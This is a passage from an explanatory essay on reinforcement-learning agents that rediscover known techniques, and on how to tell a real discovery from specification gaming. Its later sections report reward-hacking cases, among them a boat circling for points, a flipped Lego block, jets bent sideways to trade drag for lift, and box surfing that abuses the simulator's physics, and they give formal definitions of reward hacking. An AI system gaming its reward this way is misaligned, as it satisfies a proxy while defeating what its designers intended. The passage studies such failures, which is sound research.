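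An agent that has to raise drag loses reward when it tries a burst of rotation, because drag falls at first. It would lose nothing by keeping the cylinder still. An agent that has to lower drag earns reward for the same burst immediately. Control engineers call this initial move in the wrong direction an inverse response. A cyclist, for example, has to steer slightly right before turning left. The mountain car also has to back away from its goal, but its reward is the same whichever way it moves.

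The flow causes the drop, since none of the 129 settings produced it in still water. But the drop can't be the only cause of the failure, because agents with the flow map met the same drop and overcame it. The drop was also often small. Only 42.1% of the episodes with a lasting rise in drag began with a drop of 6% or more. Terpin and D'Andrea say in their later revision that their observations do not prove a unique cause. The most plausible explanation combines the misleading reward with a lack of information. An agent that sees the wake can learn which changes in the flow come before a rise in drag, while an agent without the map sees only that the drag has fallen. Terpin and D'Andrea speculate that the map leads to more accurate models and more efficient exploration.

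They also tested simpler explanations. Giving the agent a clock did not help. Across four sets of observations, all 19 runs with the map reached the 80% level for raising drag, while only one of 19 without it did, and that run didn't stay at that level. PPO and soft actor-critic were tested only without the map, and both failed, with one soft actor-critic run still failing after ten hours. It isn't clear whether the map would have helped them.

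### Finding a technique and carrying it out

Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the agents' actions throughout training, in three runs per task with the flow map, and then played each sequence back five times. During playback the motor followed the recorded speeds and nothing responded to the water. The sequences for lowering drag worked as well blind as they had originally, cutting it by 30.8% on average. The sequences for raising drag lost about three percentage points but still raised it by 19.3%. (These averages include sequences from early in training, so they are lower than the final results.)

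Blind playback can work even in a chaotic flow, where small differences grow quickly, because the task depends on the average drag over a minute and not on the path of each vortex. The cylinder's surface can move more than twice as fast as the oncoming water, and a strong, regular swing probably forces the vortices into its own rhythm whatever they were doing before. Average drag during playback was similar to that in the original episode, but drag rose and fell in a different pattern. The playbacks began in settled water, as the original episodes had, so they don't show that the sequence would work after a disturbance.

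Terpin and D'Andrea conclude that learning a skill can require much richer information than performing it. They compare this with figure skaters, who train with coaches and mirrors but perform a jump with little outside feedback. An agent that has to find a technique step by step can therefore fail to rediscover it, even if the technique is simple to write down and easy to carry out without sensors.

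However, Terpin and D'Andrea found the 0.8 Hz recipe themselves without the flow map, using only the drag sensor. They already knew to try regular swings, and they judged each setting by its average over a full minute, so a brief drop at the start had little effect. An evolutionary method, such as the one that found the Carnot cycle where gradient training did not, might get past the early drop in the same way, but they did not test one.

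Looking further ahead does not always help. *Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026) reports agents that learned directly in a wind tunnel to keep air flowing forward along a wall from which it tended to detach. They learned faster and more stably when the return covered only about as much time as the flow takes to respond. Rewards from much later mostly reflect turbulence that the action did not cause. As with Tsang and colleagues' swimmers, the agent needs to look far enough ahead to see an action's benefit, but looking much further makes learning harder.

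Measurement noise can cause failure too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), an agent reduced the drag on a body in water by learning to spin two small cylinders in opposite directions at nearly full speed. Runs with and without a noise filter on the agent's observations showed that the filter was necessary.

### Turbulent flow along a wall

Friction between a fluid and a wall is another form of drag, and it accounts for much of the cost of pumping liquids through pipes. In turbulent flow, vortices near the wall line up with the flow. Each vortex lifts slow fluid away from the wall on one side and sweeps fast fluid towards the wall on the other, which increases the friction.

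Opposition control, which Haecheon Choi, Parviz Moin and John Kim proposed in 1994, weakens these vortices. A sensor measures how fast the fluid is moving away from the wall at a small height z_d, and the wall blows or sucks fluid through tiny holes at the opposite velocity:

w_wall = −w(z_d)

where w is velocity away from the wall. Where fluid is coming down, the wall blows, and where fluid is rising, the wall sucks. *Development and control of Görtler vortices in the SD-2 serpentine diffuser* (2026) summarises earlier results for the method. It cut friction drag by up to 25%, but this fell to 19% as the friction Reynolds number, a version of the Reynolds number for flow along walls, rose from 100 to 1,000.

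Opposition control is now a common baseline for learned controllers, and several of these controllers have reduced drag more than it does in simulation. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023) reports drag reductions of 43% in a very small channel and 30% in a larger one, both greater than opposition control achieved in the same channel. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) reports that all four learned policies it compared with opposition control reduced drag more.

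In a very small simulated channel, a controller can push the flow towards a smooth, non-turbulent state, and the drag reduction then depends partly on the channel's size. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, measured how much drag reduction a policy loses when it moves to a larger channel. They divided the wall into patches and used one neural network to control them all. For each patch, the network receives the flow's velocities along the channel and away from the wall, measured just above the surrounding area, and sets the patch's blowing or suction.

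The network was trained with a gradient method in a small channel with 256 patches, where it cut drag by about 24 to 27%. In a channel with 16 times the wall area, the same network cut drag by 19.0%, less than the 22.5% from opposition control, even though it could almost have reproduced opposition control by reversing the sign of one of its inputs.

Retraining in the large channel would have been difficult because it is hard to tell how much each patch's action contributes to the drag (the credit assignment problem). The drag depends on all 4,096 patches, and the wall must not add or remove fluid overall, so changing the action at one patch alters the actions at all the others. Cavallazzi and colleagues avoided this problem with an evolutionary method, which needs only one score per run. They created versions of the network with small random changes to all 48,833 weights, ran each one in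 the large channel, and moved the weights towards the versions that scored best. After eight generations of 24 versions, which took 19 hours on one graphics processor, the network cut drag by 25.7%. Most of the gain came in the first generation. The gradient training had evidently brought the network close to a good policy, so the result doesn't show that evolution could have found one from random weights.

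Before the extra training, the network's behaviour looked like a weak and imperfect version of opposition control, the best-known technique. Afterwards, its actions instead depended mainly on the fluid's velocity along the channel, so it was tracking the long streaks of slow and fast fluid that form near the wall. Control laws of this kind are less familiar, but theorists had already derived them in 2004 and 2019. Opposition control ignores velocity along the channel, so part of the learned controller's advantage may come from having more information.

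Cavallazzi and colleagues had to subtract penalties from the score for abrupt or very strong blowing and suction. Without them, the search produced a large wave of blowing and suction that travelled along the wall, whose wavelength depended on the length of the simulated channel. In the short test used by the search, the net energy saving was 28.6% without the penalties and 24.3% with them, but over a longer run the two were almost equal.

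Cavallazzi and colleagues tested their controller at only one friction Reynolds number, about 180, so its advantage over opposition control may not hold in faster flows. Both methods also need measurements from inside the flow, just above the wall, which engineers can't easily make in a real pipe or on a wing.

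## How much of the technique was already in the set-up?

In nearly every case so far, the technique was known before anyone built the task, so a sceptic can argue that the designers did most of the discovering. Their choice of actions determines which techniques the agent can carry out and how many steps each one takes. Their choice of observations determines which cues it can respond to, and their choice of reward determines which behaviour counts as best. Together these choices fix the best policy before training starts, so on this view training only computes it.

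The usual reply is that axioms also determine theorems, but mathematicians still have to find the proofs. Wallnöfer and colleagues defend their teleportation agents similarly. They argue that simple search methods would fail on a problem of that size, and that the reward is almost always zero, so it rarely indicates how to change a failed protocol. They add that many details of a task reflect only practical limits, such as computing time. But they accept that the researchers' choice of problem and resources was a significant part of the work.

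The sceptic and the defender are mostly talking about different parts of the work. One way to separate them is to ask whether a designer who had never heard of the technique would have built the same task. Anyone studying quantum circuits might give an agent general-purpose gates, but someone who also gives it a Bell pair and rewards it for moving an unknown state to the far end probably has teleportation in mind.

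### Counting what is left to find

The size of the remaining search gives a rough estimate of the agent's share. An agent that makes n choices from a menu of k actions can produce kⁿ sequences, which in bits is

n·log₂k

Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The 7¹⁴ gate sequences in Wallnöfer and colleagues' estimate for teleportation come to 39 bits. (They call this a number of states, but it counts sequences of gates.)

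The number falls quickly if the menu contains larger ready-made pieces. These figures keep seven choices per step and change only the length of the longest sequence:

| Menu | Steps | Possible sequences | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T gate | 14 | 680 billion | 39 |
| P gate | 10 | 280 million | 28 |
| X and Z gates ready-made | 6 | 118,000 | 17 |
| Joint measurement ready-made too | 3 | 343 | 8 |

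Swapping the T gate for the P gate makes the space 2,401 times smaller, though few people would think of it as a hint.

Rewards for intermediate steps shrink the search even more. An agent rewarded only at the end has to get all 14 choices right in a single attempt. If it also earned a reward for getting the first seven right, it would have two searches of 7⁷ sequences each, about 1.6 million in total, or 21 bits. With a reward after every correct action, it would need at most 7 × 14 = 98 attempts.

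The teleportation task happens to include an intermediate reward of this kind, because four actions are sometimes enough and random choices find them about once in 6,500 trials. The simulator also shrinks the rest of the search by removing every action on a qubit that the agent has measured, which leaves only three actions for the corrections. The longest correction takes ten steps, so there are 3¹⁰ candidates, or about 59,000. The agents faced a search of about 13 bits followed by one of about 16, which fits the few hundred thousand trials they needed much better than a 39-bit search does.

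A count of sequences can also be badly misleading. The mountain car's agent has three choices at each of up to 200 steps, which comes to 317 bits, yet a one-line rule solves the problem, because an agent that responds to what it observes doesn't have to learn each step separately. The count also ignores the form of the observations, which made a large difference in the albatross study. Most importantly, it leaves out the designers' work in choosing the available actions, and nobody knows how many bits to add for an idea such as using a Bell pair.

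### Choosing among known techniques

*SpinTune* has a much larger search space than the teleportation task, but its agent has less to discover. The agent protects the spin of a defect in diamond from magnetic noise. It divides the time into segments of 4 microseconds and fills each with one of four options: no pulses, Hahn's echo, a standard sequence of evenly spaced flips called CPMG, or a sequence of unevenly spaced flips called UDD. Over 200 microseconds there are 4⁵⁰ possible combinations, or 100 bits. Physicists had already published all of these techniques, so the agent can select and arrange them but can't discover one itself.

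The training procedure makes the search much smaller than 100 bits. The agent bases each choice on only its last three, so it has 64 situations to learn about. Each longer sequence also begins with the best shorter one, so the agent chooses only one new segment at a time. A simple program could try all four options for each segment and build the whole sequence in 200 tests, whereas SpinTune uses 300 training episodes for each length.

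The mixtures are still useful. Coherence measures how much of a quantum state has survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1,000 simulated noise environments, the learned sequences kept an average coherence of about 0.45 after 200 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for CPMG alone. They also reached 82% of the coherence of a benchmark described as a brute-force search. No computer could test all 4⁵⁰ possible sequences, so the benchmark must have been a narrower search at that length.

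### A search for different ways to jump

At the 1968 Olympics, Dick Fosbury went over the high-jump bar backwards, face up, with an arched back. The Canadian jumper Debbie Brill developed the same style independently, and it has dominated the event since. In *Discovering Diverse Athletic Jumping Strategies*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) got a simulated athlete to jump this way without showing it a high jump.

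The agent, trained with PPO, earned a reward only if it cleared the bar and landed. The reward was smaller for strained poses, fast spinning or a head-first landing, but no part of it favoured any style. Yin and colleagues avoided rewarding the height of the body's centre of mass, because this can teach an agent to jump high on the spot. That height would also have been a poor measure of the flop, in which the centre of mass can pass under the bar while the body goes over it.

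Other parts of the set-up also helped the agent a lot. A model trained on about 20,000 recorded human poses kept the agent's movements close to natural ones. The recordings included flips, cartwheels and breakdancing, but no high jumps. When the researchers removed the model and started from take-offs they had already found, the agent still cleared the bar, but in unnatural poses. The model therefore mattered most for making the jumps look human, which is part of what makes a flop recognisable.

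The run-up was a stronger hint, because a separate controller imitated a recording of a curved sprint, and a curved approach is part of the flop. The agent never found the hurdle style, in which the athlete runs straight at the bar, and Yin and colleagues think the curved run-up is probably why. They also took the strength limits for the hips, knees and ankles from estimates for an athlete performing a flop. They raised the bar gradually during training, starting from 50 cm.

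Yin and colleagues also searched for variety. Training from a single take-off took about six hours, so they used a statistical model to pick take-offs likely to produce jumps unlike the earlier ones. They varied the approach angle, two components of the body's rotation and one of its velocity. They measured how different two jumps were by a single angle, which shows whether the athlete faces up or down over the bar. This is also the most visible difference between the flop and the straddle, an older style in which the athlete crosses face down.

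The first ten take-offs chosen by the search for variety produced six styles, including the flop and the straddle. Ten random take-offs produced three styles, none of them the flop. This is a single comparison with few samples, but it suggests that much of the discovery was due to the search for variety. A second stage, which rewarded jumps for differing from earlier ones, added two more styles.

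The heights the agent cleared are better evidence of rediscovery than the flop's appearance among the styles. Yin and colleagues trained each style to its limit. The agent cleared 200 cm with the flop, 195 cm with the best version of the Western roll, in which the athlete crosses the bar sideways, and 190 cm with the straddle. No one had told the agent which style was best, and the flop ranked first, as it does among athletes. The curved run-up and the strength limits may have contributed to that result.

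### When the learning rule carries the hint

Designers can also put guidance into the learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is always better in a single game, but in a repeated game the players can respond to each other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

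Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The policy of an agent that sees only the previous round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the start and one for each of the four possible outcomes. If each probability is 0 or 1, there are 32 possible policies, and 5 bits are enough to specify one. Even so, ordinary agents usually learned to defect, because each treated the other as a fixed part of the environment.

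Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, changes what the agent maximises. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. The first agent maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η·∇V₂

Here Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make to its policy, η is the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to θ₂. The opponent's change depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can adjust its play to influence what the opponent learns. For example, it can punish defection so that the opponent learns to cooperate. In 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

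Earlier methods had written reciprocity into the program. LOLA only makes each agent take into account what its opponent will learn, but Foerster and colleagues consider this crucial to the result. The exact version also gives the agent its opponent's policy and gradients, which real players don't have, but cooperation still emerged when the agents had to estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

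*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes the explicit model of the opponent's learning. Its agent, M-FOS, plays a long series of games against an opponent that keeps learning, and is trained to maximise its reward over the whole series. It learned tit-for-tat when playing against copies of itself. Against an ordinary learner, it played tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy resembling extortion.

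William Press and Freeman Dyson had described extortion strategies in 2012. With the payoffs above, an extortioner enforces the relation

own average score + 2 = χ·(opponent's average score + 2)

with χ greater than 1. The opponent can improve its score only by cooperating more, and each time it does, the extortioner gains χ times as much. The M-FOS policy approximated this relation, with scores that lay close to a straight line in its favour. Dharna and colleagues note that the theory was at most a decade older than the experiment, so the agent could easily have got there first. The set-up also does well on the test of the uninformed designer, since someone who had never heard of extortion could have built the same long game for the same reasons.

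### Only the rules, or only a goal

The sceptic's objection is weakest for AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go, not the program's designers, determined the legal moves and the winner. DeepMind (2017) announced that the program had learned the game "from scratch", but it did start with some knowledge. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists four kinds, none of which describes a good move: the complete rules, which the program also used to simulate possible continuations; a scoring method that works for unfinished positions; an input shaped like the 19 × 19 board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important.

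The published evidence on joseki is more limited than Silver's later recollection that the program found all the human ones. The timeline shows when each of five human joseki first appeared during a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. A first appearance could be a fluke, so Silver and colleagues also plot how often each joseki occurred. After 47 hours, the corner sequence the program played most often was one that professionals commonly play, and the program later preferred a new variation.

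AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. These differences make it unlikely that human play had leaked into the training.

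An agent can learn with even less feedback than a win or a loss. In single-goal exploration, it gets one target state and no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. In earlier work, such agents learned several skills for handling objects before they reached the target. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

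The agent learns to describe each state s by a list of numbers, ψ(s), so that it can predict which states tend to follow from each action. It then prefers actions that seem likely to lead to the goal, g. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, if training has matched each action to the average description of the states that follow, the agent is in effect maximising

Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)

The agent does have a reward, which is how similar each state looks to the goal. Until the agent reaches the goal, training lowers this similarity for the states it has visited, so it moves on to others. Once it succeeds, the states along the successful path become more attractive. Sutton's mountain car agent explored for a related reason, as its optimistic estimates fell for the states it had visited.

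Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account on mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. A simple version without a neural network explored in the same way. This exploration depended on describing all the states with a small set of shared features, so that learning about one state also changed the agent's view of others. These experiments show that an agent can explore effectively without a designer's reward, but they did not test whether it would rediscover a scientific technique. The designers still chose the goal, and a picture of a finished structure can reveal a good deal about how to build it.

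### What to state before writing "without being told"

Silver and colleagues had a clear criterion for their list. It covers everything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. A similar list for the high jump would include the curved sprint, the strength limits and the angle that separates face-up from face-down jumps, as well as the reward. Before claiming that an agent found a technique without being told, researchers should state:

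- every available action, and which of them already complete a step of the technique, as the ready-made strokes did for the Carnot cycle;
- every observation and the form in which the agent receives it;
- the full reward, the discount factor and the learning rule, including anything the rule assumes about other agents;
- the starting states, the training schedule and any recorded data;
- the versions they tried and dropped, since Wallnöfer and colleagues kept the best of several gate sets for purification, and Flato and colleagues' glider soared only after two additions to its reward;
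- how many runs found the technique, and what a random search or a simple program finds with the same budget;
- who judged that the behaviour matched the technique, by what measure, and whether they chose that measure before seeing the result.

These details usually let us replace "without being told" with a more exact claim. For example, the teleportation agents found the protocol when given general-purpose gates and a Bell pair, and the albatross agents learned to soar even without a reward for gaining energy from the wind.

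## When is a surprising strategy an exploit and not a discovery?

In a simulated stacking task, a robot arm had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's underside. The agent left the blue block alone and turned the red one upside down, which raised the underside by the height of a block. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give this as an example of specification gaming (or reward hacking), behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

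The flipped block surprised its designers, but some of the best results in the field are surprising too. In 2016, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked to experts like an operator's mistake but helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and write that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

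### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves two rewards. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the proxy is the stand-in on which the agent trains. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected return of a policy π under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

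J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. The expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a)·R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. The true reward and the proxy put different weights on the same frequencies. Unless the two sets of weights amount to the same thing up to scale, some small shift in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. A policy that can choose its actions partly at random can make such small shifts. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with all such policies available, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. If the agent can choose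 only from a finite list of policies, the harmful shift may not be on the list, and useful unhackable proxies always exist.

A definition that covers nearly every reward doesn't help much in judging a particular strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that an agent isn't necessarily hacking its reward just because it falls short of the best possible result, so the definition needs a threshold. It also needs a sensible proxy, since an agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would do badly for an uninteresting reason. They therefore consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the existing way of doing the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their condition in symbols:

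J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

Here π*_proxy is the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than the reference policy would.

### Two jets on a cylinder

Terpin and D'Andrea's agents changed the drag on a cylinder by rotating it. *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies* (Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier simulation in which the cylinder stayed still and the agent controlled two small jets, one on each side. The flow was two-dimensional, with a Reynolds number of 100. The jets pointed at right angles to the flow, and one always sucked in as much fluid as the other blew out, so the agent couldn't score well on drag just by using the jets to propel the cylinder forward.

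The agent, trained with PPO, observed the flow's velocity at 151 points and set the strength of the jets. Its reward was

r = −C_D − 0.2·|C_L|

where C_D is the drag coefficient and C_L the lift coefficient, a measure of the sideways force. Both are averages over one cycle of vortex shedding. The agent learned nothing at first, because random jets that change at every instant have almost no effect on the wake. Rabault and colleagues then made it hold each setting for about 7.5% of a shedding cycle, and it learned in about 200 episodes.

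The agent cut the drag coefficient by 8%, from 3.205 to 2.95, and all ten training runs gave similar results. For comparison, Rabault and colleagues simulated half a cylinder with a mirror-image flow on the other side, which stopped vortices from peeling off alternately, and got a drag coefficient of 2.93. The agent therefore removed about 93% of the drag that vortex shedding causes. It began with a burst from the jets at a third of the permitted strength, then kept the wake calmer with corrections of at most 0.6% of the flow that meets the cylinder. When the researchers turned off these corrections, the vortices quickly came back.

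In the calmer wake, the region of backward flow behind the cylinder was more than twice as large and the pressure there was higher. Engineers get a similar effect from boat-tailing, which reduces drag by reshaping a body's rear end. The agent had found another way to produce a known effect. *A Review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (Garnier, Viquerat and colleagues, 2021), which Rabault co-wrote, describes the learned control as more complicated than the regular back-and-forth forcing of earlier work.

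Without the lift penalty, the agent cut drag by up to about 18%. Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategies of Flow Control Through a Multi-Environment Approach*, show that it did this by eventually blowing the jets steadily in one direction at full strength, which bent the wake to one side and produced a large lift. Both papers call this cheating. The strategy must also work differently from the first one, because calming the wake completely would reduce drag by only 8.6%.

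Nothing in either paper suggests that the cheating strategy relied on an error in the simulation. A body that deflects the flow to one side is pushed towards the other, which is how wings produce lift. Rabault and Kuhnle describe the strategy as converting some of the drag into lift. It might be useful to an engineer who wanted a sideways force, but it would be harmful in most applications of drag reduction.

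The two formal definitions can disagree about this behaviour. Suppose the proxy is drag alone and the true reward includes the lift penalty. Changing from the calm wake to the sideways jets raises the proxy from −2.95 to about −2.63. If the average lift coefficient is above 1.6, the penalty outweighs this gain of 0.32 and the true reward falls, which is enough to count as hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the jets turned off as the reference policy, the average lift coefficient would have to exceed 2.9. Rabault and colleagues don't give this average, so the behaviour might count as hacking under one definition and not the other.

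The lift penalty also guides the agent by ruling out the most rewarding alternative, though it contains no hint about how to calm a wake. Without the penalty, the agent would not have produced the flow that resembles boat-tailing.

### Exploits that got past the penalty

Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400, with the jets in five positions. Their first reward also combined drag with a lift penalty, but it no longer guaranteed good behaviour at the higher Reynolds numbers.

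With the jets at 75° from the downstream direction and a Reynolds number of 300, the agent cut drag by 31%, compared with 28% in the two jet positions where the flow became steady. But strong, alternating sideways forces still acted on the cylinder. Because the average lift was zero, a penalty on average lift, like the one Rabault and colleagues used, would not have penalized these forces. Jia and Xu raise the possibility that the agent was cheating by giving up stable lift to reduce drag.

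A more blatant exploit appeared at a Reynolds number of 400, with the jets at 105°. Jia and Xu had adjusted the learning algorithm's settings to make training more stable, without changing the reward. The agent's reward rose smoothly and levelled off, as in successful training, but the agent had driven the jets to their limits and lift had risen to its maximum. With the original settings, the agent had failed differently, leaving the forces unsteady. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning that a better learning algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one misses, although a single comparison could be chance.

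Jia and Xu then extended the reward to

r = r₀ − C_D − ω₁·|C_L| − ω₂·(σ_D + σ_L)

where r₀ is the drag without control, C_D and C_L are again averages over time, σ_D and σ_L measure how much drag and lift fluctuate, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. This was not enough on its own. An agent that observed only the current state of the flow still couldn't steady it. When the agent also received a short history of its sensor readings, it learned to stop the vortex shedding. The best policies cut drag by 8%, 20%, 28% and 34% at Reynolds numbers of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and removed at least 99% of the swings in lift. At 400, an unsteady policy had reached 37%, so the designers gave up about three percentage points of drag reduction for a stable flow.

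### A boat, some ramps and a box

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, so the agent can earn it within the environment's rules without achieving the underlying goal. In the other, the environment is under-constrained, so even if the reward is reasonable, a bug or a missing rule lets the agent avoid the challenge.

One example of a flawed reward comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20% higher on average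 than human players.

The bonuses that Xiao and colleagues gave the mountain car could not have caused this looping, because they cancel over a closed loop (apart from the effect of discounting), but the boat's targets give a reward on every lap. Krakovna and colleagues point out that extra rewards that don't cancel this way can change which policy is best. The course layout mattered too, since without a convenient loop, the agent would have had to keep moving to find new targets.

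OpenAI's hide-and-seek players are an example of the second kind. Bowen Baker and colleagues put two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Neither team earned reward for using objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers to use ramps to get over the walls. Baker and colleagues had hoped for this sort of escalation.

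Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" relied on the way the agents moved. The simulator applied a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. In reality, a person standing on a box can push forward only by pushing the box backwards, and these two forces cancel for person and box together. In the simulator, nothing pushed back, so a force F on an agent of mass m could accelerate the agent and a box of mass M together at up to

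F/(m + M)

The hiders found an exploit too. They could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it through the wall and out of the playground, where the seekers couldn't use it.

The distinction between a flawed reward and an under-constrained environment sometimes depends on how the designers fix the problem. In an early version of hide-and-seek, the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Baker and colleagues added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. In a combat task based on the computer game *StarCraft II*, agents learned to leave the zone in which they controlled their units, after which the game's own program took over and fought well for them. Dharna and colleagues treat this as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed what happened at the boundary, but they note that it would have counted as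 a flaw in the reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

### Real physics and intended goals

Asking two separate questions about the strategy gives a classification that depends less on the repair. Would the strategy still work in the world the simulator represents? If it worked as it appears to, would it give the designers what they wanted?

| | Achieves the intended goal | Misses the intended goal |
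|---|---|---|
| **Works in real physics** | Calming the wake with jets; using ramps to get over walls; the Carnot cycle | Blowing the jets to one side; flipping the Lego block; circling for points; picking up a radio signal |
| **Works only in the simulator** | Surfing on boxes; pushing ramps through walls | Sliding along the ground on hooked legs |

A rediscovery of a useful technique belongs in the top left. Box surfing is in the bottom left because the seekers reached the hiders, which was the point of the game. Baker and colleagues would have welcomed a clever way of crossing the playground, but they objected that this one abused the physics. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid, exploiting the simulator without achieving the goal.

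*CoastRunners* is in the top row because the game doesn't represent anything outside itself. Its rules include reappearing targets, and the strategy works in the game that people play. The open-path loophole in the heat engine would also go in the top right.

Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary method to configure a real electronic circuit as an oscillator, a device that produces a steady wave. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and they left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. To help the search get started, they rewarded any output signal, even noise. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without oscillating properly. It was using the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were stable enough to pass the test, which lasted two thousandths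 of a second, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

The strategy worked in real physics, since no simulator was involved, but only in that laboratory. Moving the circuit away from the computers would have removed the signal. An answer to the first question therefore has to include the conditions under which the strategy works. Any claim about the calm wake needs similar limits, because the simulations were two-dimensional and a real wake can also vary along the cylinder's length.

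### Does it depend only on what the designers wanted?

A sceptic can argue that "exploit" is just a name for a result the designers didn't want. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They write that specification gaming can be a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. On this view, the agent that flipped the Lego block did its job, and whoever wrote the reward made the mistake.

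Whether a strategy counts as an exploit or a discovery can depend heavily on the designers' purpose. For example, standard walking tasks for a simulated humanoid end the trial when the robot's body drops too low. Batra and colleagues (whose work Dharna and colleagues also describe) removed this rule because they wanted to find as many ways of moving as possible. The robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The standard rule would have ended the trial at the fall, but this way of moving counted as a discovery because the goal was variety. Similarly, one-bit teleportation was a loophole only because Wallnöfer and colleagues wanted the standard protocol.

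These examples show that a change of purpose can move a strategy between the columns of the table but not between the rows. Even a designer who wanted to travel by box surfing couldn't do it, because a real box won't carry its rider forward without an outside force. Whether a strategy depends on an error in the simulator is a factual question, so people with opposite goals should give the same answer.

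The second question is also less subjective than the sceptic suggests, because whether a strategy achieves a stated goal is a matter of fact, even though the designers choose the goal. If the goal is low drag with little sideways force, anyone can measure both. But designers often notice part of their goal only when an agent ignores it. Jia and Xu, for example, added a penalty for fluctuations after seeing them. This is reasonable engineering, but it weakens a claim of rediscovery. Researchers who reject every unfamiliar result as cheating and revise the reward until a familiar one appears have partly selected that result themselves.

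A better objection to the first question is that every simulator departs from reality somewhere. Beeler and colleagues' engine, for example, had no friction. If any dependence on an unrealistic assumption made a strategy an exploit, the Carnot cycle would be an exploit. Exploits differ from discoveries in what happens when the assumption becomes more realistic. With a little friction, an engine close to the Carnot cycle loses a little efficiency and remains a good engine, but box surfing would stop working if the simulated agents had to push against whatever they stood on. In intermediate cases, a strategy will keep part of its advantage, so the rows of the table are better understood as the ends of a scale.

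The first question is already settled for an agent that acts in the real world, since anything that works there works in real physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are still relevant to such agents, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designers. For example, a system that directs traffic might exploit a security hole in the road network's software that its designers never considered. A reward can also be flawed without a simulator. Terpin and D'Andrea's reward counted only drag, so a strategy would have scored just as well if it also produced a large sideways force.

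## Which tests separate a real technique from a flaw in the simulator?

Simulators advance time in discrete steps, approximate what happens when bodies touch, divide fluids into cells, and often let motors respond faster than real ones can. Any of these departures from physics can give an agent reward that it would not get in the real world.

### Free energy from a finite time step

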